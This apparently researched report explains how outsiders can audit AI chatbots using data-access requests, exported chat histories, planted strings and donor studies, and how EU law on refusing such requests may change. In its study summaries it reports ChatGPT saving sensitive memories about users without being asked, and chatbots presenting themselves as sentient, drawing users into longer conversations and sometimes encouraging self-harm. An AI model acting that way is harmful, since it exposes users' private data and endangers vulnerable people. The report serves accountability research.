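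**Membership tests** check whether a text is unusually easy for a model to predict, which can suggest that the model was trained on it. The auditor compares the probability the model assigns to the participant's page with the probability it assigns to similar pages that it cannot have been trained on. CNIL says such tests can sometimes show whether a model has learned about a person. But a page can also be predictable because it is full of stock phrases or because other sites quote it. Many commercial chatbots also don't show users the probabilities needed for the test.

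Modest error rates can ruin the result. Imagine a test that flags 30% of the pages a model trained on and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These figures are illustrative too:

| Of 1,000 pages tested | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model trained on 500 | 150 | 25 | 86% |
| The model trained on 50 | 15 | 47.5 | 24% |

The same test is fairly convincing in one sample and mostly wrong in the other, and the auditor usually does not know which kind of sample she has. A result pooled over many pages is safer than a claim about one participant.

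**Planted strings** deal with the problem of guessing. The auditor publishes a random sequence of words on a web page and keeps 999 similar sequences to herself. After the developer trains a new model, she compares the probabilities it assigns to all 1,000. If the model wasn't trained on the published sequence, that sequence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable. This controls the rate of false alarms but not of misses. A string that appears on one page may affect the model too little to detect, and if she repeats it across many pages, the developer may remove the duplicates from its dataset.

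Planting also allows a test of the developer's own search for personal data, and this test doesn't depend on what the model memorised. Each participant puts a new email address of their own on a page they control. The address has to belong to a real person because the right of access doesn't cover the data of invented people. The web server's log records which crawlers fetch the page, although some may not identify themselves. After a few months, the participants send access requests that include the email address but not the page's location.

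| Developer's crawler in the log? | Developer finds the address? | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The search works for this page |
| Yes | No | The developer discarded the page, removed the address or searched badly. Ask which, and now give the page's location |
| No | Yes | The developer probably got the page from another company or an unidentified crawler. Ask for the source |
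| No | No | Nothing |

With 20 or 30 participants, the auditor could estimate how often the developer finds an address on a page that its crawler has fetched. That rate would be a rough upper limit for other people, because every planted page contains the email address the developer is looking for, while most pages that mention an ordinary person do not.

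## Auditing a deployed chatbot from users' exported conversations

Chatbot users can get a copy of most of their conversations, even if they cannot find out whether the developer trained on their old blogs. These records show how the system behaved with a real person, often over several years. Researchers now collect whole histories from hundreds of users at a time, mostly ChatGPT users.

### What a ChatGPT export contains

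OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes two ways for users to get a copy of their data. They can press a button in the settings or make a request through the company's Privacy Portal, which also works for people who cannot sign in. Either can take up to seven days. The download link for a settings export expires after 24 hours, so participants have to check their messages daily. Business and Enterprise accounts have no export button, so donated histories will contain little of what people do on employer-managed accounts.

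OpenAI describes the file's contents only briefly. Its *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* lists conversations, the files used in them, and account and conversation metadata. People who write software to read the exports have documented much more. The table draws on two pages about a conversion program, *ChatGPT Export Format* and *Data Models*, and on *OpenAI / ChatGPT* from Portable AI Memory, a project for moving chat histories between services.

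| Part of the export | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Messages, with the time of each | What the user asked, what ChatGPT answered, and how long the exchange lasted |
| Model name | Whether behaviour changed when OpenAI switched models |
| Tool use, such as web searches and code | What ChatGPT looked up, and whether its answer matches the pages it found |
| Ratings | Which answers the user marked as good or bad |
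| Settings | Whether the account currently allows training |
| Uploaded and generated files | What the model was working from |

ChatGPT keeps the old version when a user edits a message, so a conversation in the export is a tree. An auditor who reads only the latest branch will miss the answers that made people rephrase their questions, but reading all the branches in chronological order will reconstruct a conversation that never took place. By default, the conversion program also omits messages marked as hidden, so working from the original file is safer.

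The export format changed at least twice in the first half of 2026. OpenAI began to split conversations across several numbered files in mid-February, according to *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html*. In June, Martian Software, which makes a program for reading exports, warned that another change was causing errors (*ChatKeeper 2026.02.048-adventure (Adventure Build)*, 2026). A script that opened only the first numbered file would miss many of the heaviest users' conversations and make their use look moderate.

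### Exports from Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's Claude produces a similar export. Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude*, which its makers checked against a real export of 90 conversations, lists the contents as messages, times, web searches and a separate file of memories, with no model name. An auditor could try to infer the model by comparing message dates with Anthropic's release dates, but this fails if users can choose between models. Attached files are also missing, according to the notes in *claude_ai_export.rs*, code from pond, another program that reads these exports. The download link expires after 24 hours, as with ChatGPT. According to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*, members of company accounts can export their chats only if the account's owner allows it.

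Google's Gemini is harder to audit because its history comes as an activity log of separate exchanges. In July 2025 a blogger found 2,448 of them in one export, with nothing to show which belonged to the same conversation (Krausality's *I Tried Exporting My Gemini Chats* (2025)). Portable AI Memory's *Google / Gemini* reports a conversation identifier in the web link attached to each entry. Google may have changed the format, or it may differ between accounts. An auditor should first check a few files for the identifier, since a failure that builds up over a hundred messages can't be seen in ungrouped exchanges. Participants must also choose the JSON format, because the export is usually a web page, as a guide from the University of Michigan describes.

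| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations | Yes, with edited versions | Yes | Only if the exchanges can be regrouped |
| Times | Each message | Each message | Each exchange |
| Model name | Usually | Not listed | Not listed |
| Tool use | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Memories | As tool calls inside conversations | In a separate file | Not listed |
| User's ratings | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

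"Not listed" means these descriptions do not mention the item, but some exports may still contain it. A common format would make exports easier to compare. The Data Transfer Initiative has written one for people who want to switch services (*AI & Data Portability*), and it covers messages, context and metadata.

### What an auditor would want and may not find

**System instructions** are the text a developer places before the conversation to set the model's behaviour. ChatGPT's export includes the instructions a user wrote. It also has a category for system messages, but the developers' lists do not show that this includes OpenAI's own instructions. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) used copies of the instructions for three OpenAI models that outsiders had reverse-engineered and put online.

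**Safety-filter flags** are not in any of the lists. The export shows a refusal as ordinary text, so an auditor cannot tell whether it came from the model or a separate filter.

**Inferences about the account** appear as memories, but the lists include no age estimate or risk score. ChatGPT's account file can contain a birth year, with no indication of whether the user supplied it.

**Hidden reasoning**, the text some models produce before they answer, is partly included in exports. ChatGPT's export can contain "thoughts" with a summary of each, or only a note of how long the model spent reasoning. Claude's has "thinking" blocks and a field for reasoning that was cut off. An auditor should not assume that either is complete.

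**Experiment assignments** matter because companies test changes on some users before others. ChatGPT's settings file contains feature flags (switches that turn functions on for an account), which may offer clues. No list includes an experiment's name or the group a user was in. If two participants get different answers to the same question, an auditor can't tell from the export whether OpenAI was testing something on one of them.

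A provider may hold more of a conversation than the user saw. According to Google's *Export Gemini data*, Gemini writes three draft responses to each prompt and displays one by default, but the export tool for administrators includes all three. An auditor who treated every draft as an answer would be judging Gemini partly on text that users may never have seen.

Participants can ask in writing for any of these missing items, though the company may object that an item would reveal a trade secret.

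### What ChatGPT remembered about its users

ChatGPT's memory feature saves facts about a user and draws on them in later conversations. Users can ask it to remember something, but it can also save a detail without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used exported conversations to find out what ChatGPT had saved about 80 people.

The 80 came from a group of 300 people whom Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had recruited for *Bowling with ChatGPT* through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Everyone needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The researchers explained how to get chat histories under Article 15, and participants uploaded their files to the researchers' website. Participants earned $5 for the conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 for optional files. The researchers did not collect the file with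 names and contact details. About a third of the 80 lived in the United States and may not have had a right under Article 15, but OpenAI offers its export tool there too.

The export contained no ready-made list of memories, so Dash and colleagues rebuilt one from the traces of tool use:

1. They searched for messages from "bio", the internal tool with which ChatGPT saves, changes and deletes memories, and kept those confirming that it had updated its record.
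2. Each confirmation pointed to the message before it, in which ChatGPT had called the tool. That message contained the text of the memory.
3. They then went back to the user's last message, to see what had prompted it.

This produced 2,050 entries from 1,058 conversations. They belonged to 65 of the 80 people.

**How often ChatGPT saved a memory unasked.** Dash and colleagues searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save", "note that" and "forget". Only 84 of the 2,050 saved memories (4%) followed a message with such a request, so they concluded that ChatGPT had acted on its own in 96% of cases. That figure is inexact because the search was crude. It would miss "keep this in mind", and it might miss requests in other languages, though 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in a language other than English. Even if the search had missed four requests for every one it found, ChatGPT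 would still have saved about 80% of the memories unasked.

The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label personal and specially protected data in each entry, using the GDPR's definitions. GPT-4o labeled 28% of entries as containing personal data. That is a narrow reading, because anything ChatGPT saves about an identifiable user is personal data. The figure is better understood as the share of entries containing something like a name or an occupation. GPT-4o labeled 7% of entries as containing specially protected data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. More than half of the users with saved memories had at least one such entry, and 35% had one about their health.

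OpenAI said on its help pages in January 2026 that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively. The study suggests that this training did not always work. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were labelled sensitive, but the keyword test found only 84 requests of any kind. Even if every request had concerned sensitive data, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive entries unasked. The labels are imperfect, since GPT-4o agreed with human checkers only 74% of the time, but a user who finds one unrequested entry about her illness has enough evidence for a complaint about her own case.

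**Psychological content.** Of the entries, 52% described a state of mind, such as a user's fear of failure over career decisions. Nearly three-quarters of these recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Emotions appeared in 14% of them and beliefs in 11%.

**Accuracy.** The study reports that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had written, but it defines this figure as the average share of a memory's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history. That history includes earlier memories, so a mistaken memory could support a later one. When each memory is compared only with the message that prompted it, the share falls to 47%. In a separate, more informative rating, GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as stated or closely paraphrased by users, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. One person asked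 for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o did not see.

Dash and colleagues also trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's choices. They estimate that if ChatGPT had saved something from every message, the share of entries with personal data would have risen from 28% to between 32% and 35%. Their tool suggests less revealing wordings, such as a general question about quitting in place of "I really need to quit smoking cannabis".

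The study covered a small number of regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, and OpenAI may have changed the memory feature since. The method also finds only memories that appear in a surviving conversation, so if someone deleted the chat in which ChatGPT saved a memory, the export would not show how it arose. ChatGPT has a separate setting for drawing on past chats, as OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* shows, so it may use information about a person that it never saved as a memory.

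### What other donated histories have shown

All 300 donors together supplied 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, which let Karnam and colleagues study change over time. The share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to around 60%. The share for users' messages, on a similar measure, stayed between 20% and 30%. The researchers reasonably conclude that the change came from the model, although their loose measure counts even the word "I" as human-like.

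They also looked at whether users followed ChatGPT's suggestions for what to discuss next. The share of conversations in which users did so at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Human checkers agreed with only 75% of the labels behind this result, but random labelling errors would not explain such a large rise. Longer conversations might explain part of it, because each extra message gives ChatGPT another chance to make a suggestion.

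Complete chat histories differ from the chats that people publish. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from a free service whose users knew that others would see them. Its regular users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.0 in the donated histories. *ShareChat* (2025) collected conversations from links people had shared, so it probably favours chats they were happy for others to read.

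Amani and colleagues extended the collection to 613 users of four chatbots and studied when each one searches the web. Their data shows how misleading it can be to compare donated histories directly:

| Chatbot | Donors | Share of donated exchanges with a search | Searches when given the same 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 310 | 6.1% | 140 |
| Claude | 102 | 2.6% | 825 |
| Grok | 100 | 5.6% | 766 |
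| DeepSeek | 101 | 4.8% | 584 |

The third column is calculated from the study's totals. Claude searched least often in the donated histories and most often in the controlled test. The histories cover different people, questions and years, and they include older models that searched less. For the test, the researchers sent real users' opening messages to one recent model from each company through its programming interface.

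That controls for the questions, but the results may not match what people see in the apps, where each company adds its own instructions. To measure the effect of these instructions, Amani and colleagues swapped them between OpenAI's models. o4-mini searched in response to 634 of the prompts with its own instructions and 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. The choice of model mattered more, because GPT-5.3-chat searched in response to at most 169 whichever instructions it had. An auditor can copy this design by using donated histories to find realistic prompts and then testing a suspected cause under controlled conditions.

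Other studies cover different groups of users. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) used the full exports of 36 American undergraduates. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) drew on 1,252 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, whom earlier privacy research had largely neglected. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) collected chatbot conversations along with Google and YouTube histories from 212 people in India, so researchers can compare what someone tells a chatbot with what they search for.

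Conversations are unusually revealing, and removing the account details does not make them anonymous. Karnam and colleagues found that people had disclosed personal data in 35% of them. Some researchers protect donors by keeping no link between a person and their file. The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned that this would make it impossible to delete a history later. Without a link, researchers also cannot contact a donor whose file contains something alarming. An auditor who expects to send follow-up requests or file complaints should therefore keep a link and store it separately.

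### How many donors a rare failure needs

Memories are common enough to study with 80 people. The failures that worry regulators most, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, are presumably much rarer, so finding none in a small study is weak evidence that they don't happen.

Suppose a failure affects a share *p* of users. The chance that it affects none of *n* randomly chosen users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. For large samples it is very close to 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 80 donors it is

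3 ÷ 80 = 3.75%

So if a study of 80 people finds no cases of a failure, the failure could still affect one user in 27. The table applies the rule to the studies above, as if none of their donors had been affected.

| Donors, none of them affected | Upper bound | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (Dash and colleagues) | 3.75% | 1 in 27 |
| 300 (Karnam and colleagues) | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 613 (Amani and colleagues) | 0.49% | 1 in 204 |
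| 1,252 (*Vulnerabilities in Personalization*) | 0.24% | 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

To rule out a harm that affects one user in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 donors. If 10% of the people invited donate, the auditor would have to invite 300,000 people, and paying each donor $5 would cost $150,000. A harm that rare would still affect 10,000 people on a service with 100 million users.

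The auditor needs more donors than the rule suggests, because the rule holds only if the auditor recognises every case. Nobody can read 30,000 histories, so software has to search them. If it catches 60% of cases, the auditor needs 50,000 donors. Among 30,000 donors there would be about three real cases, and software that wrongly flagged one history in 1,000 would add about 30 false ones, so people would have to read everything it flagged.

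The rule also requires donors to resemble other users, and they may not when it comes to harmful conversations. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared people who donated their chats with Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, with people who did not. The donors used a browser extension instead of an access request. The most intensive users were less likely to donate. If they are also the people most at risk, even a sample of 30,000 donors could miss the harm.

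Failures that could happen in anyone's conversation are easier to detect. If a chatbot leaked its instructions in one conversation out of 10,000, regardless of the user, the 138,000 conversations from 300 donors should contain about 14 cases. This calculation doesn't work for harms concentrated in a few people, because a thousand more conversations with someone who is not vulnerable would reveal almost nothing about those harms.

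### Recruiting people who were harmed

To study how a rare harm happens, it is better to look for people who have experienced it. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Family members could also share logs, so the study could include a person who had died by suicide, whom an ordinary donation study could not have recruited.

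The 19 logs contained 391,562 messages. The researchers read samples, wrote definitions of 28 kinds of message, and had a Google model apply them to the rest. The model labeled 21% of the chatbots' messages as presenting the chatbot as sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send and receive them.

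Two researchers checked every message that the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent ones, which shows why counts of rare events need checking before publication. They did not search the unflagged messages in the same way, so there may have been more messages of both kinds.

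After the suicidal messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. That 10% is only about seven cases, and one or two people could account for most of them. The study gives two different figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violence after a violent message, 33% and 17%, so it is safest not to rely on either.

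This design shows that a failure exists and how it unfolds, sometimes over thousands of messages. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that general collections of chat logs do not cover such long exchanges with vulnerable people. But the design cannot show how common the failure is. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that contained no sign of delusions, so finding delusions in all 19 is not evidence of how common they are among other users.

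The study also has no comparison group, so we can't tell whether it is unusual for a chatbot to present itself as sentient in 21% of messages. An auditor could build one by applying the same 28 definitions to chat histories donated by ordinary users of the same models in the same months. If the behaviour were just as common among people who came to no harm, it would be a less likely cause of the harm, though it might still endanger a vulnerable minority.

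### Checking a chatbot export with a test account

All these studies depend on exports that nobody outside the companies has shown to be complete. Test accounts could help check this, as they did for TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. As of early December 2026, there was no known published study comparing a chatbot's export with an independent log, although one may exist.

A tester would use a real person's account, save the traffic between the browser and the company, and work through a script like this one:

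| What the tester does | What the export should contain |
|---|---|
| Sends 100 fixed prompts, spread across several models | Every message and answer, with the right time and model |
| Edits some messages and asks for new answers | Both versions |
| Rates ten answers | Ten ratings, linked to the right conversations |
| Asks questions that need a web search | The search terms and the pages found |
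| Asks the chatbot to remember one fact and mentions another in passing | A trace of each memory that the app's settings page shows |
| Switches off training halfway through | The new setting and, ideally, the date of the change |
| Asks a harmless question that a filter is likely to block | The refusal, and any flag attached to it |
| Deletes a conversation | Probably nothing |

OpenAI warns that an export cannot restore deleted chats, and Anthropic leaves deleted messages out of the exports that companies request for their staff. Either provider might still hold a copy for a time, so the tester should ask for the deleted conversation in a separate letter.

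The saved traffic may also contain data that the tester did not plan for, such as a filter result or the name of a test group that the company's server sent to the browser. If the export leaves this data out, the tester knows that it existed and can ask for it by name. The company may still hold such data on its own servers even if none appears in the traffic.

For ChatGPT, the tester should request one copy of the account's data through the settings and another through the Privacy Portal on the same day. If the Portal's copy contains more, researchers who relied on the settings export have been working with incomplete files.

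## Contesting a refusal under a changing law

Suppose the woman in Dublin asked a chatbot company to tell her who had received her conversations, and it replied with a link to its privacy policy. She can challenge that answer without a lawyer and at little cost, but a ruling may take years. Meanwhile, EU lawmakers are deciding whether to give companies more grounds for refusing requests like hers.

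### From a reminder to a court

The requester should first send a reminder, which is sometimes enough to get an answer. The reminder should list each missing item, set a deadline for the reply and mention the data protection authority.

If that fails, she can complain to the authority where she lives, where she works or where the breach took place. Complaining is free, and a non-profit such as noyb can do it on her behalf. She should attach the request, proof of delivery, the company's replies and her list of what is missing. If the authority does not tell her within three months how the complaint is progressing, she can take the authority to court.

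A company that operates across the EU usually deals with one lead authority, in the country of its main EU office. If a user in Vienna complains about a company with its main office in Dublin, the Austrian authority passes the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The woman in Dublin would avoid this transfer because her own authority would already be in charge. The lead authority must show its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object.

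Some authorities try to settle a complaint before they decide it. The Irish authority treated the complaint about OpenAI's training data as withdrawn after the requester stopped replying. An auditor who wants a ruling should therefore have participants answer every letter and say in writing that the complaint stands.

If the requester and the company don't settle, the authority decides the case and can order the company to answer in full. Either side can appeal to a national court. The requester can also sue the company directly, normally in the country where she lives, but she may have to pay the company's legal costs if she loses.

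| Step | How long it took in cases already decided or settled |
|---|---|
| Reminder | A few weeks |
| Transfer to the lead country | 11 months from the Dutch complaint about OpenAI to the Irish authority's first letter to the company |
| Settlement | 19 months from the same complaint |
| Decision by an authority | Between four and seven years for three complaints about streaming services |
| Court | Four years from RW's request to Austria's postal company to the CJEU's ruling |

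Authorities should become faster under a new EU regulation on cross-border cases, which applies from April 2027. It generally gives them 15 months to investigate and allows another 12 for the most complex cases.

### The streaming complaints

In January 2019 noyb filed eight complaints against streaming services, including Amazon, Apple Music, Spotify, Netflix and YouTube. According to noyb (2025), none of the services had answered access requests properly. Sweden's authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor (about €5 million) in June 2023, and the Dutch authority fined Netflix €4.75 million in December 2024.

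The YouTube complaint took the longest of the three. Google, YouTube's owner, had supplied only a fraction of the complainant's data and had withheld information about purposes, storage periods, recipients and tracking cookies. It argued that the case belonged in Ireland, which noyb blames for much of the delay. It also argued that the request was too vague, although the complainant had listed the data he wanted.

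The Austrian authority rejected Google's arguments and ordered it to comply. It also found that Google could not answer by referring the complainant to several download tools and a general privacy policy. noyb announced the decision on 29 August 2025 and said the delay was five and a half years, but more than six and a half years had passed since January 2019. Google then had four weeks to comply or appeal.

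The decision is useful to auditors because AI developers also answer requests with export tools and links, but it is much less useful as an example of how to get data. If a participant had to wait six years for records of how a chatbot treated her, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. An auditor should design the study to produce a result even if the company never supplies the missing data, and treat a complaint as a way to improve answers to later requests.

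Only about 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to noyb's January 2025 calculation from official statistics. That figure covers every kind of data protection case, including weak ones. At least two of the eight streaming complaints led to fines, so a well-documented complaint about an access request may be more likely to result in one.

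A court may also annul a fine. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, mainly over how it had used personal data to train ChatGPT and what it had told people about this. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The case was one of the few in which a European authority had penalised a chatbot developer, though access requests were not central to it. For an auditor, an order to answer is more useful than a fine, because only the order produces data.

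### Whether a company can question the requester's motive

In October 2023 the CJEU decided the case of a German patient who suspected a dentist of making mistakes and asked for a copy of the dental records (C-307/22). The dentist wanted to charge the patient for the copy, as German law allowed. The CJEU held that patients do not have to give reasons for such a request, and that the first copy is free even if they want it for a purpose unrelated to data protection, such as a malpractice claim.

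A dispute over a newsletter subscription tested how far this goes. According to Reed Smith's *Access denied*, a man subscribed to the newsletter of the German optician Brillen Rottler in March 2023 and sent an access request thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing reports and blog posts that said he routinely subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. The man demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal.

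The optician could lawfully refuse if it proved that this was his aim. In CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a press release of 19 March, the court explained that even a person's first request can be "excessive", and therefore abusive. The company has to show two things about the requester:

- He was not trying to learn how it processed his data or to check whether this was lawful.
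- He intended to create the conditions for compensation artificially.

A company may use public reports of many earlier requests and claims as evidence. Courts must also consider whether the person had to provide the data, why he provided it, how soon afterwards he made the request and how he behaved. The CJEU left a court in Arnsberg to apply these factors to the man's case, so the dispute was unresolved three years after his request.

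The judgment also helps people with genuine complaints. E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages*, an analysis by an Austrian law firm, points out that a breach of the right of access can itself justify damages. The person must prove actual harm, which can include losing control of her data or not knowing whether a company has processed it. She gets nothing if her own conduct was the main cause of the harm.

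The two rulings are consistent. A requester still doesn't need to give a reason for her request, but a company may look for evidence of abuse and has the burden of proving it.

### Would a research campaign count as abuse?

A campaign that asks existing users to request their data is very different from the Brillen Rottler case. If the woman in Dublin has used a chatbot for a year, she sent it messages to get answers. She wants to know what the company did with those messages, and she has not asked for money. A hundred requests like hers do not become abusive because they use the same template, since each person is asking about her own data.

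Test accounts look more suspicious because they can match several of the circumstances the CJEU listed. An auditor may open an account only to request its data, provide information that nobody required, and send the request within days. But she is trying to find out how the company processes the account's data, and unless she also plans to claim compensation, the company cannot show the aim that made the optician's case abusive.

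Payments from researchers create a smaller risk. A company could argue that a participant who receives $5 for donating her file cares only about the money. Even if a court agreed, the payment would differ from the compensation at issue in the ruling, because it comes from the researchers and does not depend on a breach of the law.

A campaign that recruited people by promising them damages would be in real danger. If its website told volunteers to open an account, send a request and collect €1,000 for a late answer, the company could submit that page as evidence. Researchers who also want to support compensation claims should keep those claims separate from recruitment and limit them to participants who suffered real harm.

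Some doubt remains because the ruling does not list every form of abuse. Covington's *EU Court Defines Limits to the GDPR Right of Access* (2026) explains that a request can be excessive because of its nature as well as the number of requests. A company might try to extend this to requests made purely for social science, such as a study of teenagers' moods. Case C-307/22 is a good answer to that argument. An audit of the company itself has a stronger answer, because the CJEU says the purpose of the right of access is to check whether processing is lawful.

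### The proposal to change Article 12(5)

Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets a company refuse a "manifestly unfounded or excessive" request or charge a reasonable fee for it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening this exception as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several EU data laws. Under the proposal, a company could also refuse if the requester abused GDPR rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data".

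The proposal would also make abuse easier to prove. A company would need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive. The Commission explains that companies can prove abuse only up to a point because the requester holds most of the evidence. Its examples of abuse include people who try to provoke a refusal so they can demand compensation, and people who offer to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. The Commission also wanted requesters to be as specific as possible, and would have treated "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive.

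The Brillen Rottler dispute shows that small firms can face people who make a living from refused access requests, and paying such a person may cost less than fighting the claim. Turki reports that the Commission also says the whole package would boost competitiveness and could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers far more than access requests, so it is weak evidence for this particular change.

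The effect of the change would depend on how "abuses" is interpreted. Mondaq's *Digital Package on Simplification* calls the practical impact speculative because a company would still have to show abuse. On that reading, requesting data for a different purpose would not be enough on its own to justify a refusal. But a company that wanted to delay could read the clause more broadly and leave the requester to complain, which can take a long time, as the YouTube case shows.

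In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities objected to the wording. They welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted it to depend on an abusive intention, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. That requirement would keep the exception for people who manufacture claims and protect those who want their data for a lawsuit, a news story or a study.

Campaigners went further, with noyb (2026) advising lawmakers to reject the change completely. It argues that companies complain about abuse while failing to answer most of noyb's own requests properly. Its *GDPR Omnibus* adds that most companies rarely receive access requests, and that the large technology firms, data brokers and credit agencies that receive many have automated their answers. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that companies could refuse, delay or charge for requests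 that were not exclusively about data protection. Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus* calls the proposal a nearly word-for-word copy of industry's lobbying demands.

In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec took four successful cases about workplace data, including those of the Uber and Ola drivers, and asked how each might have gone under the proposed rules. Turki reports their conclusion that employers would have more ways to resist requests. An employer could object, for example, that a worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. Workers might then have to narrow their requests, challenge refusals or hire a lawyer to get information that the employer already had.

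The study also covers a proposed change to Article 22 that would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under this change, Uber could have argued more easily that it needed automated fraud detection. The drivers might still have been entitled to an explanation, but would have found it harder to argue that the decision was unlawful.

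This exercise shows which arguments companies would gain, but not how courts would have ruled on them. It also tests the Commission's wording, which the member states have since tried to change.

### Where the Council and Parliament stand

The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, moved towards the authorities' view. It removed the phrase about purposes other than data protection. Under the draft, a company could refuse a request if it demonstrated "an abusive intention", taking all the circumstances into account. Repeated requests would not automatically be excessive, though they could indicate such an intention. The draft also appears to drop the lower standard of proof and the sentence about overly broad requests.

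Auditors should still be wary of parts of the draft. One of its examples of abuse is a person who requests data to demand compensation later. Read literally, that could cover a worker with a genuine claim, although another example refers more narrowly to breaches the requester deliberately provoked. The draft also applies the test to rights other than access, and even to complaints. A data protection authority could therefore reject a complaint as abusive, and a company might urge it to do so when a hundred participants complain in the same words.

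The table compares how some typical requests might fare. Apart from the final row, its entries are predictions.

| Request | Current law | Commission's proposal | Council's June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks whether a company trained on her chats after she opted out | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| A participant gets her watch history for a study of gambling advertisements | Valid | Open to challenge | Valid |
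| A driver gathers evidence for a pay dispute | Valid | Open to challenge | Probably valid, but arguable if the driver wants compensation |
| An auditor opens a test account and requests its data two weeks later | Probably valid | Open to challenge | Probably valid |
| Someone subscribes to a newsletter to provoke a refusal and claim damages | The company can refuse | The company can refuse | The company can refuse |

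The Commission's wording would do least harm to audits of how a company handles data, because these are plainly about data protection. It would be a greater threat to audits that use personal data to study something else, such as pay or recommendations.

The member states agreed on their final mandate, a 179-page text numbered 14756/26, on 21 October 2026, after ambassadors had failed to agree on 7 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes the text and how it came about, and the late changes it mentions concerned trade secrets and a report on the burden for small companies. The published accounts of the mandate concentrate on cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data. The June approach to access requests may well have survived, but an auditor should check Article 12(5) in the October text before relying on that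 approach.

The definition of personal data could matter just as much for AI audits. Under the Commission's proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that could not identify the person it concerned. A developer could have removed the account numbers from its training copies and argued that the right of access no longer covered them. White reports that the member states kept the existing definition. But they also want new rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), and Rijo calls the result a "relative" definition. Developers may therefore still try this argument.

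Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Business groups were also dissatisfied. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in completely the wrong direction.

The European Parliament has no position yet. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rijo cites an analysis in which noyb rated 248 of the centre-right EPP group's amendments as weakening privacy. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. It can negotiate with the member states only after that, so on that schedule the leaders would miss their goal of finishing before the end of 2026. Until a new law applies, companies must follow the current Article 12(5), as the CJEU has interpreted it.

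### The UK's limit on searches

British law already gives companies another argument, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 entitles a requester only to what a company can find through a "reasonable and proportionate search". Parliament backdated this rule to January 2024, and British courts had already applied a similar one.

The EU's data protection authorities take a stricter view. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the right of access has no general exception for requests that take a lot of effort to answer, although a company can refuse an excessive request or show that it cannot identify the requester.

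The difference matters most for training data. Finding the conversations in a user's account takes little effort, so a British company would struggle to call that search disproportionate. It could more easily make that argument about searching billions of documents for a common name, unless the participant supplies page addresses that the company can look up.

In a study that covers both the UK and the EU, the auditor should record which law applies to each participant, because the same reply could be adequate for someone in Manchester and incomplete for someone in Madrid.

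### Preparing for each ground of refusal

An auditor can answer most objections in advance. The "protocol" in the table is the study plan, which the auditor should date and store before anyone sends a request.

| The company's objection | What to put in the request | What to put in the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| The requester only wants compensation | A sentence on what she wants to learn, and no demand for money | The research question, and a rule against recruiting people with promises of damages |
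| The requests are repetitive | What has changed since the last one, such as a new setting or a shorter history in the latest file | How often each person will ask, and why |
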